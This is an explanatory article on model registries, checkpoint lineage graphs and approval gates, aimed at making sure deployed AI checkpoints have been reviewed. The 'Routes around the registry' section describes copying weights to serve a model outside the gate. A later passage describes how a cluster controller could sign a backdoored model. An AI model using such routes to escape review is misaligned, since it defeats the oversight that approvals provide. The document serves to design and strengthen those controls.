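# Model registries and checkpoint lineage as a basis for approving AI models

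## What checkpoints, registries and lineage graphs are

A large language model consists mostly of its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts a little at a time. A checkpoint is a saved copy of those weights at one point in training or after a later change. Developers save many checkpoints, test some of them and use a few, either inside the company or in a product. A developer's safety policy may require a review before certain uses. Reviewers test what the model can do and how it behaves, and someone with the authority to decide approves or refuses the use. An approval is of little use unless people can tell which checkpoint it applies to. This is difficult because checkpoints are large files that look much alike, and most of them descend from other checkpoints. Engineers therefore keep records of where each one came from and what happened to it, mainly in model registries, metadata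 stores and lineage graphs.

### Why there are so many checkpoints

Training jobs save checkpoints at regular intervals, if only so that they can resume after a crash. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) re-ran the later training stages of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. It saved a checkpoint every 1,000 updates in the first two of those stages, every 500 in the third, and every 200 steps in the final stage, which was reinforcement learning.

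Developers also run parts of training in parallel. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes two simultaneous runs of one middle stage for the 32-billion-parameter version of the successor model. The team merged the results, then fine-tuned at four learning rates (the learning rate sets the size of each adjustment) and spent about twelve hours evaluating and merging before settling on a checkpoint. They tried a range of learning rates again in the next stage. They finished Olmo 3 Think 32B about 56 days after starting, using a cluster of 1,024 GPUs. After its release, they continued their best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days, which produced Olmo 3.1 Think 32B.

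Research multiplies checkpoints even faster. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) used 297 checkpoints of one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to study a single attribute, its leaning towards one American political party or the other. Three starting checkpoints, three training methods and eleven data mixtures gave 99 of these. Paths with one more stage, in two possible orders and with three mixtures in the middle, gave the other 198.

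Nobody intends to use most of these files. A checkpoint from the middle of a run is usually a worse model than one from a complete run on the same number of tokens (word fragments). *EvoLM* (2025) compared models from complete runs on 20 or 40 billion tokens with checkpoints saved at the same counts during a 160-billion-token run. The checkpoints did worse on both general tasks and mathematics. A likely reason is that developers lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, after these checkpoints were saved.

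Frontier companies publish less about their checkpoints, but the pattern seems to be the same. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes "snapshots" from various points in training and a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. Its evaluations are of the final snapshots unless otherwise specified. The two products have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards.

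### An example family

An imaginary developer has a family of seven checkpoints. B is the base checkpoint, produced by pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Fine-tuning, further training on a smaller, more specific dataset, turns B into S. Reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training strengthens whatever earns a high score, turns S into R. The developer reviews R and approves it for internal use, for example as a coding assistant for its staff.

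R takes a lot of memory and time to run, so an engineer makes a smaller version, Q, by quantization, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision. Meanwhile, the training team continues reinforcement learning on R for a few more weeks and gets R2. Someone else has fine-tuned B on different data to get F. Merging combines the weights of several checkpoints into one, for instance by averaging them, without any new training. Merging R2 with F produces M.

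Every member of the family except B is a derived checkpoint, meaning one made from one or more earlier checkpoints. Derived checkpoints also come from distillation, which trains a smaller "student" checkpoint to imitate the outputs of a "teacher", and from conversion, which rewrites a checkpoint in another file format.

The family is invented, but its structure is common. *Coopshift* (2026) assembled 21 publicly released checkpoints from seven model lineages, each with a base checkpoint, a fine-tuned one and a further-trained one, which correspond to B, S and R. Olmo 3.1 Think is related to Olmo 3 Think roughly as R2 is to R.

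### Where the records are

Information about R sits in several systems, and since vendors use the names loosely it helps to go by what each system holds.

An experiment tracker is software that logs the settings, metrics and outputs of each training run. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) gives MLflow and Weights & Biases as examples, and lists hyperparameters, dataset references and infrastructure settings among the things trackers record. The imaginary developer's tracker would hold the learning rate and reward curve for the run that made R and for every failed attempt at R.

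The artifact store holds the files themselves. An artifact is any stored object that the records track, such as a dataset, a checkpoint or an evaluation report. The store may be ordinary cloud storage. A listing of its contents shows paths, sizes and dates, but may not show which job wrote a file or what that job read.

Those links belong in a metadata store, which is a database that records artifacts, the jobs that used or produced them, and the connections between the two. In the guide to TensorFlow's *ML Metadata*, a widely available library for building such a store, an engineer registers a trained model by creating an entry with a type, a name, a version number and a path to the model file. The weights stay in that file, and if someone later overwrites it, the entry does not change automatically.

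A model registry is a catalogue of selected model versions with their history and approval status. MLflow, for example, is an open-source platform that includes a tracker and a registry. Each model in its registry has a unique name and numbered versions, and each version links to the run or notebook that produced it. An alias is a movable label, such as "champion", that points to one version. Serving software can load whatever version the alias points to, so moving the label changes the model in production. The registry in Kubeflow, an open-source toolkit for machine learning pipelines, is meant to connect experimentation with production. The engineer who deploys a model uses it to find the latest version and check that it has been approved.

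R is in the registry because somebody selected it. The hundreds of checkpoints that the same run saved along the way are probably not there, and their absence doesn't indicate a problem.

### The lineage graph

The links in the metadata store form a graph. Let *A* be the set of artifacts and *J* the set of jobs, where a job is one run of a program that reads some artifacts and writes others. The lineage graph is then

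*G* = (*A* ∪ *J*, *E*), with *E* ⊆ (*A* × *J*) ∪ (*J* × *A*).

An edge (*a*, *j*) means that job *j* read artifact *a*, and an edge (*j*, *a*) means that job *j* wrote artifact *a*. Edges therefore run forward in time, and they never join two artifacts or two jobs directly. An artifact has at most one incoming edge, from the job that made it. A dataset that came from outside has none. With the jobs in parentheses, and with datasets and code left out, the example family looks like this:

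```
B      → (fine-tuning)             → S
S      → (reinforcement learning)  → R
R      → (quantization)            → Q
R      → (more reinforcement l.)   → R2
B      → (fine-tuning, other data) → F
R2, F  → (merge)                   → M
R      → (review)                  → approval of R
```

Different systems use different names for the same structure. *PROV-DM* (2013), a general model for records of origin from the web standards body W3C, calls artifacts "entities" and jobs "activities", and names the two relations "used" and "was generated by". TensorFlow has artifacts, executions and events, where the events are the edges. *Understanding Data Science Lifecycle Provenance via Graph Segmentation and Summarization* (2018) gives a small example in the W3C vocabulary, in which a "train" activity uses a model, a solver and a dataset, and generates weights and logs. Someone named Alice is responsible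 for the activity.

The graph has to be acyclic, meaning that following the arrows from any node never leads back to it. *AiiDA 1.0, a scalable computational infrastructure for automated reproducible workflows* (2020) derives this from causality. An output exists only once its job has run, so it cannot have been an input to that job or to any job upstream. The argument assumes that an artifact doesn't change once written. Suppose the team loads R from a file path, trains it further and saves the result, R2, to the same path. A record that identifies artifacts by path now contains a job whose input is its own output. Identifying artifacts by content hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's bytes, removes the loop because R and R2 have different bytes and so different hashes.

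The graph is still needed when a checkpoint has a hash. Two training runs of the same procedure end with different weights, and Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that a checkpoint's hash authenticates the file but contains no information about the process that produced it. They regard the graph's recorded edges as the only authoritative account of that process.

Some systems leave out the job nodes. *MGit* (Hao, Mendoza and colleagues, 2023) proposes a lineage graph in which every node is a model. One type of edge links a model to those derived from it, and another links successive versions of the same model. The recipe for making a model is an optional function attached to its node. This graph is compact and can represent merges, since a model may have several parents. A graph with job nodes is more convenient for approvals, because a review is itself a job that reads a checkpoint and test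 results and writes a decision. *RoboLineage* (2026), a system for robots' data and control policies, works this way. Each review, training run and deployment ticket becomes a node with edges to whatever it depended on, and a correction is added as a new node so that the earlier one is kept.

### Tracing backward and forward

A backward trace starts at an artifact and follows the arrows in reverse to find everything that went into it. M came from a merge job that read R2 and F. R2 came from a job that read R, R from a job that read S, and S from a job that read B. F came from a different job that also read B. The trace therefore reaches B by two routes, and the checkpoints that went into M are R2, F, R, S and B. Q is not among them because no job leading to M read it.

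It is easy to misidentify a checkpoint's parent by guessing from names. *Coopshift* needed the parent of the fine-tuned InternLM2 model. The public checkpoint internlm2-7b has the obvious name, but the model card documents training from internlm2-base-7b, and internlm2-7b has had additional pretraining. Choosing by name would have meant testing the wrong checkpoint.

A forward trace follows the arrows from an artifact to everything made from it. From R it leads to Q, R2, M and the approval of R. If the developer learns that the dataset behind S contained something it should not have, the forward trace from that dataset includes S, R, Q, R2 and M, but not F. Cesarano and Monperrus describe a case where no such trace was possible. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified more than a thousand instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a public collection of five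 billion image-text pairs, and recommended that developers deprecate the models trained on it where feasible. Nobody could automate this because no software connected the dataset to its descendants.

Checking an approval means following the graph's arrows both forward and backward. The approval of R is a descendant of R, and no arrow runs from it to M. Someone checking whether M has passed a review first looks for an approval one review job downstream of M and finds none. Going back from M to R and then forward again leads to an approval, but it is for R. Whether that approval should also cover a quantized copy or a merge two steps away depends on the developer's rules and can't be determined from the graph.

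An edge in a lineage graph does not prove that one model contributed to another. W3C notes that a chain of use and generation is necessary for one thing to derive from another, but not sufficient. A training job might load an old checkpoint only to compare scores with it, and the graph would then list that checkpoint as an ancestor even though it contributed nothing to the new model's weights.

### What counts as an unreviewed model

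A model is unreviewed if somebody puts it to a use that requires approval and no approval covers that use. So a checkpoint's status depends on its use. R is approved only for internal use, so it can help the company's own engineers, but it would be an unreviewed model if it answered questions from the public. A checkpoint saved halfway through the reinforcement learning job that produced R has no approval, but keeping it in storage breaks no rule. Testing it would normally be allowed too, since reviewers have to run a model to examine it.

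An approval gate is a rule that blocks a stated use of a model until a recorded review has allowed it. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes blocking alignment evaluations that must come before internal use. An initial period of restricted deployment followed, before the models became more broadly available inside the company as coding agents. When OpenAI found workloads that did not comply with the new safeguards, it paused them until they did.

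Whether a model is unreviewed depends on what people did, which the records may not show. If a reviewer approved Q by e-mail and nobody logged the decision, Q is a reviewed model with a lineage gap, meaning a missing node, link or required field in its lineage graph. A model that reviewers rejected but somebody runs anyway counts as unreviewed here, even though the reviewers looked at it closely.

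Suppose an engineer finds a model answering requests on an internal server under the name "assistant-new", and no path in the graph connects it to an approval. It could be R under another name, Q if somebody made the copy by hand outside the recorded pipeline, or R2 or M, which nobody has examined. If the records cannot connect a model in use to an approval, how likely is it that nobody reviewed it?

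## How lineage records are captured

A lineage graph contains only the links that a program or person recorded, usually while a job was running. This section follows the job in the example family that reads the parent checkpoint S and a dataset of prompts, and writes R, a checkpoint that people went on to use.

### The records of one training job

ML Metadata is part of TensorFlow Extended (TFX), Google's platform for production machine learning, and stores four main kinds of row. Artifact rows record the artifacts in the lineage graph, execution rows record the jobs, and event rows record the edges between them, marking each artifact as an input or an output of a job. Context rows describe groups, such as a project, an experiment or an owner. Attribution rows assign artifacts to these groups, and association rows assign executions to them.

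Artifacts, executions and contexts also have types, which an engineer registers in advance with a list of properties. TensorFlow's guide then records one training task in nine steps. With invented identifiers and properties, those steps would leave the following rows for the job that made R:

```
written earlier, by the job that made S
  Artifact  11  Checkpoint  uri=/ckpt/S

before training starts
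  Artifact  12  DataSet     uri=/data/prompts-v4
  Execution 70  Trainer     state=RUNNING
                            commit=9f3c2e1  image=train-env:5.2
  Event         artifact 11, execution 70   DECLARED_INPUT
  Event         artifact 12, execution 70   DECLARED_INPUT

after training ends
  Artifact  13  Checkpoint  uri=/ckpt/R
  Event         artifact 13, execution 70   DECLARED_OUTPUT
  Execution 70  (same row)  state=COMPLETED
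  Context    5  Experiment  name=assistant-rl
  Attribution   artifact 13, context 5
  Association   execution 70, context 5
```

Either the training script or platform code wrapped around it writes these rows. Weeks may pass between the first group of new rows and the second. If the machines fail in that time, the store keeps an execution in the state RUNNING with inputs but no output. If the script saves R but crashes before recording it, R exists on disk with no node in the graph. Intermediate checkpoints also have no rows unless the script adds them.

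The script should look up the existing row for S, using the library's function for finding artifacts by path. If an engineer instead creates a new row with the same path, S will have two nodes. Only the new node will have an edge to the job that made R, so a backward trace from R will stop at the new node without reaching B.

Someone investigating R later will want to know its data, code, environment and parent. In this example, the data and the parent are artifact rows that point to paths. TensorFlow's *mlmd.proto.Artifact*, the reference page for artifact rows, lists fields including an identifier, type, name, path, state and timestamps, but none for a content hash, so a developer who wants one has to add it as a property. The execution row includes the code commit and the container image (a package of the software that the job runs with) only because the developer in the example registered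 properties for them. The guide mentions that a context can hold commits, but its sample code records no commit or environment. The sample's only input is one dataset, so an engineer who copied it would produce a valid record of R that doesn't include its parent.

### Declaring inputs and outputs in code

MLflow and Weights & Biases record lineage mostly through calls that users add to their training scripts. An MLflow script opens a run, which has its own identifier, and everything the script logs before closing the run belongs to that run. A Weights & Biases script calls one function for each artifact it uses and another for each artifact it produces.

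Databricks' *Manage model lifecycle in Unity Catalog* gives an example in which the lineage record depends on a line of code separate from the training step. Unity Catalog is Databricks' system for governing data and models, and includes a hosted version of MLflow's registry. The example script loads version 0 of a table, trains a small model on it, and calls a function named log_input, which saves the table's identity with the run. When the user registers the model, Unity Catalog links the model version to that table. Without the log_input call, the script would train the same model but record no link to the table. If the user named a different table in the call, the link would be wrong and nothing in the script would detect the error.

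Databricks automatically captures data lineage for models that users log through its feature store, a managed collection of prepared model inputs. For a model trained on an ordinary table, the link between the model and its data in Unity Catalog depends on the user's code.

Some libraries record part of a model's lineage automatically. *yProv4ML* (Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore, 2025) describes a library whose users call functions to start a run, log parameters and save model versions, much as in MLflow. The library adds the environment variables and required software libraries on its own, and writes everything in the W3C's provenance format. Users can still forget to log the data and the parent model.

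*Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* (Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore, 2025) describes a later version that lets users mark a logged item as an input and treats every unmarked item as an output. Suppose a script makes R from S and logs S, but its author forgets to mark S as an input. The graph then wrongly shows S as an output of that job, which leaves R with no recorded parent and gives S two incoming edges instead of one. A check for artifacts with two producers would find the mistake, provided that the job that actually made S is in the same graph.

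Much of the work on a model also happens outside the script. Padovani and colleagues point out that researchers often lose track of improvised changes to a dataset and the console commands they used to set up an environment. They plan to store those commands, and possibly the differences between the code that ran and the last commit. Those differences matter because an engineer who edits a file and starts a job without committing leaves a record that points to the wrong code. Re-running an experiment from its record alone is still a goal.

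A team with members at Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran the library on the Frontier supercomputer while training models of 100 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 8 to 128 GPUs. Padovani and colleagues still think provenance is underused in machine learning. Collecting it can slow a job down, adding the calls takes effort, and the benefits come later and may not be obvious to the person doing the work.

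### Records written by the pipeline

A pipeline platform starts each step and supplies its inputs, so the platform can write the lineage records itself. A simple TFX pipeline has one step that imports data, one that trains a model and one that deploys it, and ML Metadata records all three without any logging calls from the user. Kubeflow also stores its pipeline runs in ML Metadata, and can draw one lineage graph across several runs that share an artifact. Amazon's SageMaker also keeps lineage for the jobs it runs.

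Platforms differ in when they record lineage. Databricks (2022) published slides on a version of Kubeflow in which a separate program, the metadata writer, watches the containers that run each step and adds metadata for those that complete. Under that design, a step that saved a usable checkpoint and then failed would apparently leave no record.

Platforms miss work that people do elsewhere, such as a quick fine-tuning run on a spare machine. They can also miss inputs inside the pipeline. If the training code contains the path to S, and the platform passes only the dataset to that step, the platform records the dataset but not S. One remedy is to build the job and its record from the same description. Gypscie, a system from Brazil and France used in rainfall forecasting for Rio de Janeiro, sends each job to the target computer in a bundle with the specification of the steps, the identifiers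 of the input datasets, the code and a container with the software libraries. Porto, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) explain in *Gypscie* that the system records provenance for the artifacts it produces, but people have to register datasets from outside. The user also decides whether one artifact counts as a version of another. If an engineer enters R2 as a new model instead of version 2 of R, someone who searches for R's successors by version number alone could miss it.

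*Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (Xin, Miao and colleagues, 2021) gives an idea of how much a platform can record automatically. It analysed ML Metadata records from 3,000 TFX pipelines at Google. Over about four months, these pipelines trained more than 450,000 models, and the records contained 7.7 million execution nodes and 20 million artifact nodes. On average, a pipeline updated its models seven times a day. Only about one retraining in four led to a deployment. The other models were not deployed for reasons such as being no better than the old one, failing a validation check, or the platform limiting how often it deployed models.

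Such numbers would be hard to reach if people had to remember to log every record. They don't show how complete the records were, because Xin and colleagues worked from what TFX had recorded, so a model trained outside TFX could not appear in their data. They also included only pipelines that had trained and deployed at least one model. The models were quite different from today's large language models. They served products such as advertising, video recommendations and maps, and about a third of the training runs involved no deep neural network.

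The graphs were difficult to read because a pipeline's whole history often formed one connected graph. Training runs shared data, and some began from the weights of an earlier model, which is called warm-starting. Xin and colleagues cut each graph into "graphlets", each containing one training run, the steps that led up to it, and the later steps that belonged to its model. In their worked example, one cut goes through a warm-start edge. This makes sense for measuring the resources each model used, but someone checking an approval would need that edge because it connects a model to its parent.

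### Records assembled afterwards

Some organisations leave their tools as they are and combine the records later, as does AI4EOSC, a European platform for scientists who use machine learning. Heredia, López García and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI4EOSC* that the process starts when a developer commits a change to a model's code repository and Jenkins, a program that builds and tests software automatically, detects the commit. The platform then gathers the model's descriptive metadata, the computing resources used in training, the training metrics from MLflow and the build and test results from Jenkins. It stores each piece in its original form and uses mapping rules to combine them into one graph in the W3C's vocabulary. In the paper's demonstration, the graph connects a commit, a numbered build and a training run with its own identifier.

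Heredia and colleagues chose this design because their platform's components are diverse and run independently, so adding recording code to all of them is hard. They accept that the graph can contain only the details those components already provide. yProv, the wider project that includes yProv4ML, captures finer detail by adding recording code to the pipeline, which suits settings where one team controls the whole pipeline.

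Gaps in the underlying records also appear in the lineage record. AI4EOSC's users can log their runs to MLflow, but if a scientist trains a model without logging the run, there are no metrics to gather. A commit triggers the collection, so if someone trains a checkpoint and copies it elsewhere without committing anything, the platform doesn't gather its history.

### Manifests in the SLAI T-Rex project

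*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), by the AI Training Platform Team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, shows these methods working together on a model close to the frontier in size. It describes further training of DeepSeek-V4 models, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion parameters, to solve operations research problems such as scheduling and facility location. The work had five stages: continued pretraining on texts from the field, supervised fine-tuning on worked examples, conversion of the weights to a standard format, deployment on a server, and evaluation.

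At the end of each stage, a program writes a manifest, a small structured file with the actual paths, the main environment settings and the links to earlier stages. The manifest stays next to the stage's output, and a central registry made of JSON files holds a copy. The converted weights therefore have their history in the same directory, where another team can read it even if the central registry is unavailable. The links between stages come about in different ways:

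| From | To | What creates the link |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | Supervised fine-tuning | A match between the path the first run saved to and the path the second loaded from |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Converted weights | The converter writes the training run, checkpoint directory and iteration into the new manifest |
| Converted weights | Deployment | The launch script reads the manifest in the weights directory |
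| Deployment | Evaluation | The evaluation program reads the deployment manifest, if someone has supplied a reference to it |

Each link also has a confidence level, which makes the record more useful than a graph in which every link looks equally certain. "exact_manifest" means that one stage read a manifest from the previous stage, and "path_match" means that two separate records contain the same path. "missing" means there is too little information to establish the link. The team has reserved a fourth level, "inferred_from_log", for future use.

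The links support the project's own findings. The smaller model scored 48.73% on one benchmark when fine-tuned directly and 59.39% when fine-tuned after continued pretraining. To attribute the difference to continued pretraining, the team has to know which checkpoint the second fine-tuning run started from, and the registry's evidence for that is a path match. This is decent evidence, but the paths would still match if someone had overwritten the files between the two runs. Even an exact manifest has a similar weakness, because if someone puts new weights into a directory and leaves the old manifest there, the launch script will read the history of the old weights.

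For approvals, the link to evaluation is the most important of the four, because reviewers rely on test results. It is also the easiest to leave out. Without the reference, the evaluation still runs normally and produces a score, but nobody can automatically trace that score to particular weights.

Engineers can also add earlier work to the graph by pointing the registration tool at old configuration files, checkpoint directories or converted weights. Until they do, the team's dashboard labels runs from before the system existed as "missing", even if nothing else is wrong with them.

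### Why re-running a job cannot replace its record

If someone loses the build log of an ordinary program, they can often compile the program again and get a new log. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that training offers no such second chance. Some of the reasons lie in the arithmetic. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them affects the result. In standard double precision,

(1 + 10¹⁶) − 10¹⁶ = 0, but 1 + (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) = 1.

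GPUs may schedule additions in a different order on each run, and software may choose different routines for the same operation. The resulting small differences grow over millions of training updates, so two runs of the same job end with different weights.

In a standard security check for software, independent parties recompile a program from its source code and suspect tampering if the result differs from the published file. Retraining a model can't provide this check when untampered training runs produce different files. An attacker who controlled the training cluster could produce a model with a hidden backdoor, and the cluster would still issue a properly signed record for it. Relying on a signed lineage record therefore means trusting whoever controls the system that signs it.

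Perfectly repeatable training would not do much to make up for a missing record of R's inputs. Someone could test a guess about the inputs by running the job again, but they would still have to come up with the guess, and each test could take weeks of computing for a large model.

The argument is weaker for steps that involve no training. Cesarano and Monperrus propose dividing a pipeline into parts, checking repeatable steps such as preprocessing and quantization by comparing files, and relying on signed records only for training. If the record of Q disappeared, an engineer could quantize R again with the same software and settings and compare the result with Q. The same should work for a merge that only averages weights, if the engineer can work out which checkpoints were merged and in what proportions.

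AI4EOSC and SLAI T-Rex both add to their graphs after the event, but they do so by collecting traces that other programs wrote at the time, such as configuration files and metrics, rather than by reconstructing missing training records. Deletion can destroy those traces too. Databricks warns that deleting a model from Unity Catalog permanently removes its stored files and all associated metadata.

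### Models with several parents

Cesarano and Monperrus also argue that existing tools handle the structure of AI model lineage badly. A merged checkpoint has several parents, and so does a distilled one, which depends on both a teacher and a dataset. They contend that SLSA and in-toto, two frameworks for signed statements about how people produce software, can represent only repeatable steps with a single parent.

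As a claim about data structures, this seems too strong. By their own description, a compiled program derives from source files, a compiler, settings and other packages, which is already several inputs. In ML Metadata, the merge that produced M needs one extra row:

```
Event   artifact R2, execution 91   DECLARED_INPUT
Event   artifact F,  execution 91   DECLARED_INPUT
Event   artifact M,  execution 91   DECLARED_OUTPUT
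```

Google's pipelines already had graphs like this in 2021. Xin and colleagues describe warm starts, training steps that distilled a model from another step's output, and models that generated data for other models. The same library stored these records. The project-specific scheme in *SLAI T-Rex* is a more limited chain in which each stage refers to one predecessor, so a merge would need a manifest with a list of parents.

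Recording what each parent contributed is harder. The three rows above don't show whether M is an equal average of R2 and F or nine-tenths R2. In a distillation job, "input" could mean the teacher, the checkpoint that supplied the student's starting weights, or an old model the script loaded for comparison. Google Cloud's hosted metadata service has the same kind of event row with room for labels, so an engineer could mark one input as the teacher and another as the starting point. But teams would have to use the same labels before anyone could search for all the students of a given teacher.

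Distillation can also leave a parent out of the lineage record entirely. The teacher often writes its answers to a dataset first, and the student's training job reads only that dataset, so the path from teacher to student runs through the job that generated the answers. If nobody recorded that job, the dataset looks external and the student appears to have no teacher. The SLAI team fine-tuned on self-distilled data, but the five stages in its chain do not include data generation. The team does keep separate lineage metadata for the synthetic texts used in continued pretraining, including the revision of the prompts.

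Cesarano and Monperrus would also include policy decisions in the graph, such as the safety thresholds and promotion criteria that determine which checkpoint a developer releases. If the developer lowers a required test score, it may release a different checkpoint even though the data, code and training settings are unchanged. A graph of only training jobs would not show why the checkpoint changed.

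## How a registry approves or blocks a model

Promotion criteria matter only if someone applies them before a model goes into use. A developer can apply them through its registry, which gives each model version a status. Certain people have permission to change that status, and the deployment software reacts to the change.

### From registration to deployment in SageMaker

Amazon documents this process in detail for SageMaker, its cloud platform for machine learning. Suppose the imaginary developer trains R there and wants to use it as an internal coding assistant.

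An engineer registers R, or the last step of the training pipeline does so automatically. R becomes a numbered version in a group that holds all versions of the same model. According to Barking Iguana's blog post *Governed Model Promotion on SageMaker*, a version can carry evaluation reports, statistics on the training data, instructions for running the model and any other metadata the developer adds. It also includes a simplified model card (AWS, *Update the Details of a Model Version*, 2026). Versions from a pipeline start with the status PendingManualApproval.

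Someone then changes the status to Approved or Rejected, in a web console or through code. AWS's *Register a model version in the SageMaker AI model registry* assigns this job to "the data scientist or MLOps team" (MLOps engineers run models in production). The data scientist may well have trained the model, so the same person can train and approve it unless the developer sets permissions to prevent this. The command for changing the status has a field for describing the decision, but AWS's *update-model-package* lists it as optional, so an engineer can approve R without giving a reason. A pipeline can also approve a version without human involvement, by comparing its test results with a threshold.

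The new status goes out as an event through EventBridge, Amazon's service for passing notifications between programs. If the developer has written a rule that starts a deployment when an approval event arrives, R goes live. Without such a rule, "Approved" is only a label. Amazon's ready-made project templates include the automation, and AWS's *Update the Approval Status of a Model* gives the effect of each change:

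| Change of status | Effect |
|---|---|
| Pending to Approved | Deploys the approved version |
| Pending to Rejected | None |
| Rejected to Approved | Deploys the approved version |
| Approved to Rejected | Deploys the latest version that still has the status Approved |

The last row describes a rollback. If R is version 1, R2 is version 2 and both are approved, rejecting R2 puts R back into service. This is convenient in an emergency, but R may have passed its review under an older and weaker policy. The second row also has a drawback, because rejecting a pending version does not take it down if an engineer has already deployed it by hand.

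The deployment system in this design checks little besides the status field. It does not re-examine the test results, so it relies on whoever changed the status to have been careful. The field also does not record what a model is approved for. The developer has approved R for internal use only, but the status "Approved" would be the same if R were approved for public use.

### Lifecycle stages and permissions

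Amazon partly fixed this in November 2024 with a feature it announced in *Amazon SageMaker Model Registry now supports defining machine learning model lifecycle stages* (2024). A version can now have a stage, a status within that stage and an optional description. The predefined stages in AWS's *Set up Staging Construct Examples* run from Proposal and Development through QA and PreProduction to Production and Archived, and developers can define their own. The imaginary developer could add a stage called InternalUse and mark R as Approved there. However, the field holds only one stage at a time, so once somebody moves R to Production with the status PendingApproval, only the event history can show that R was approved for internal use.

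Stages also allow a registry to separate a model's author from its approver. In a sample policy from AWS, a data scientist can mark a version as Approved in Development, but in Staging can only request approval by setting it to PendingApproval. A quality assurance specialist has a separate policy. Anyone who tries to set a stage without permission gets an error.

The sample policy's conditions apply to the stage and the status within it, but not to the older approval status, which is a separate field. If the deployment rule reacts to the older field, the administrator has to restrict that field too. Amazon's sample code makes the change under a role, which several people may share, so the record would show which role approved R but not necessarily which person.

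### MLflow's move from stages to aliases

Each model version in MLflow's registry used to be in one of four fixed stages: None, Staging, Production or Archived. ZenML, which makes a pipeline tool that works with MLflow, describes aliases as the more flexible replacement. According to Databricks' *Migrate workflows and models to Unity Catalog*, the hosted registry allows up to ten aliases, which users name themselves. Users can also label models with tags.

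Tags and aliases now split a job that one field used to do. Under the old system, moving R to Production both recorded a decision about R and changed which model a program got when it requested the production model. Now a tag might label R2 as awaiting review while the "production" alias already points to it, and the alias determines what runs. If the developer wants the tag to affect what runs, it has to write a program that checks the tag before anyone moves the alias or loads the model.

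In the older hosted registry, a user could also file a transition request to move a version to another stage. Databricks' *List transition requests* shows that an open request included the user's name and the time. Moving an alias takes a single call with no request beforehand.

Who can decide depends on the installation. A team that hosts open-source MLflow itself has to connect it to a login system, according to Barking Iguana. Without one, anybody who can reach the server can move an alias. In the hosted version, account-level permissions in Unity Catalog have replaced the registry's own, so an administrator can control and audit access in one place. In either version, the administrator still has to make sure the people who train a model can't also move its production alias.

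### The gate as a rule

An approval gate that does not rely on a single status field needs a few more checks. In pseudocode:

```
may_use(files, name, version, use):
    v = registry entry for (name, version)
    if v does not exist:                             BLOCK
    if hash(files) ≠ v.content_hash:                 BLOCK
    for each field in required_fields(use):
        if v has no value for field:                 BLOCK
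    for each test in required_evaluations(use):
        if v has no report of test
           on v.content_hash:                        BLOCK
    if v has no approval a with
           a.content_hash = v.content_hash
           and a.use = use
           and a.approver authorized for this use
           and a.approver ≠ v.author:                BLOCK
    ALLOW
```

The program that loads the model should apply this rule to the files it is about to load. If it receives an alias, it first looks up the version the alias points to. The hash comparison detects when somebody has overwritten R's files with R2's without changing the registry entry. It also stops Q from running under R's entry. Q needs its own entry and approval, unless the developer's rules let R's approval pass to copies of this kind.

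Evaluation reports must also include the hash, so an untraceable score like those possible in the SLAI T-Rex project would not satisfy this rule.

The last check is the easiest to get wrong. If a pipeline registers R, the registry may list the pipeline's service account as the author. The engineer who trained R then counts as someone other than the author and can approve it. The author field should list the people who started the job and made the main choices.

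The rule also doesn't evaluate the evidence. R would pass the fourth check even if its report showed that it had failed a safety test, so the approver has to read the report. If nobody has falsified the entries, the rule does guarantee that an authorized person other than the author signed off on these exact weights for this use.

### Blocking and warning

A developer could replace every BLOCK with WARN. The model would then run, and a message would go to the engineer and perhaps to a safety team.

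Suppose the staff start 200 models a day for experiments, and 5% lack a required field for harmless reasons such as a crashed logging script. A blocking gate would stop ten launches a day. If each takes half an hour to sort out, the staff lose five hours of work daily, and more when the only person who can fix the record is asleep in another time zone. A registry failure would be worse, because the gate would find no records and block every launch, including the restart of an approved product. Researchers who are blocked often enough will look for ways around the gate.

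Warnings barely inconvenience researchers at first, but someone has to read and follow up ten of them a day while the flagged models are already running. If nobody does, engineers learn that they can ignore the warnings, and the gate no longer prevents anything.

It seems sensible to vary the response by use. Loading a checkpoint on an isolated machine to test it might need only a warning, while giving it to the whole staff or to the public should require a complete record. Urgent cases could follow guidance for US banks from 2011, which was adopted by the FDIC (2024), the federal insurer of bank deposits. Control staff may temporarily excuse a model from the usual review, but there should be safeguards such as a deadline for finishing the review and limits on the model's use in the meantime. In the pseudocode, this would be a second kind of approval with a named approver, a narrow use and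 an expiry date, after which the gate would block the model again. Researchers could keep working, and the developer would have a list of the models it was running without a full review.

### Routes around the registry

These rules don't apply to a program that never checks the registry. An engineer who can read R2's storage location can copy the weights to a spare machine, start a server and send colleagues the address. Each step may be technically trivial for someone who trains models professionally. The registry sends no event, and R2's entry, if one exists, stays at PendingManualApproval.

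A developer can make such routes harder to use by putting the gate in the software that allocates GPUs, so that no server starts without passing the check, or by letting only the approved serving system read finished weights. Both measures are stronger than a gate in one deployment pipeline, but neither blocks every route, because people who continue training R or measure its abilities must be able to load it. A training job can also generate text from the model, as reinforcement learning does constantly, so a machine allocated for training can do much of what a server does.

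To find models outside its registry, an organisation has to inspect its systems (for example, running processes, network traffic or storage) or ask its staff which models they use. Banks have mostly relied on asking staff.

### Model inventories at US banks

Banks use models to estimate such things as the chance that a borrower will default. In April 2011, two US bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 11-7. It advises banks to keep an inventory of models in use, under development for use or recently retired.

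The full text, as adopted by the FDIC, suggests what each entry should contain. Several items resemble those in a registry: the model's purpose and restrictions on its use, its inputs, any other models it depends on, the people responsible for it, and the dates of completed and planned validation (the banks' term for review). The entry should also list any exceptions to policy and the period for which the model should remain valid. A variation of a model that needs its own validation gets a separate entry, cross-referenced to the others.

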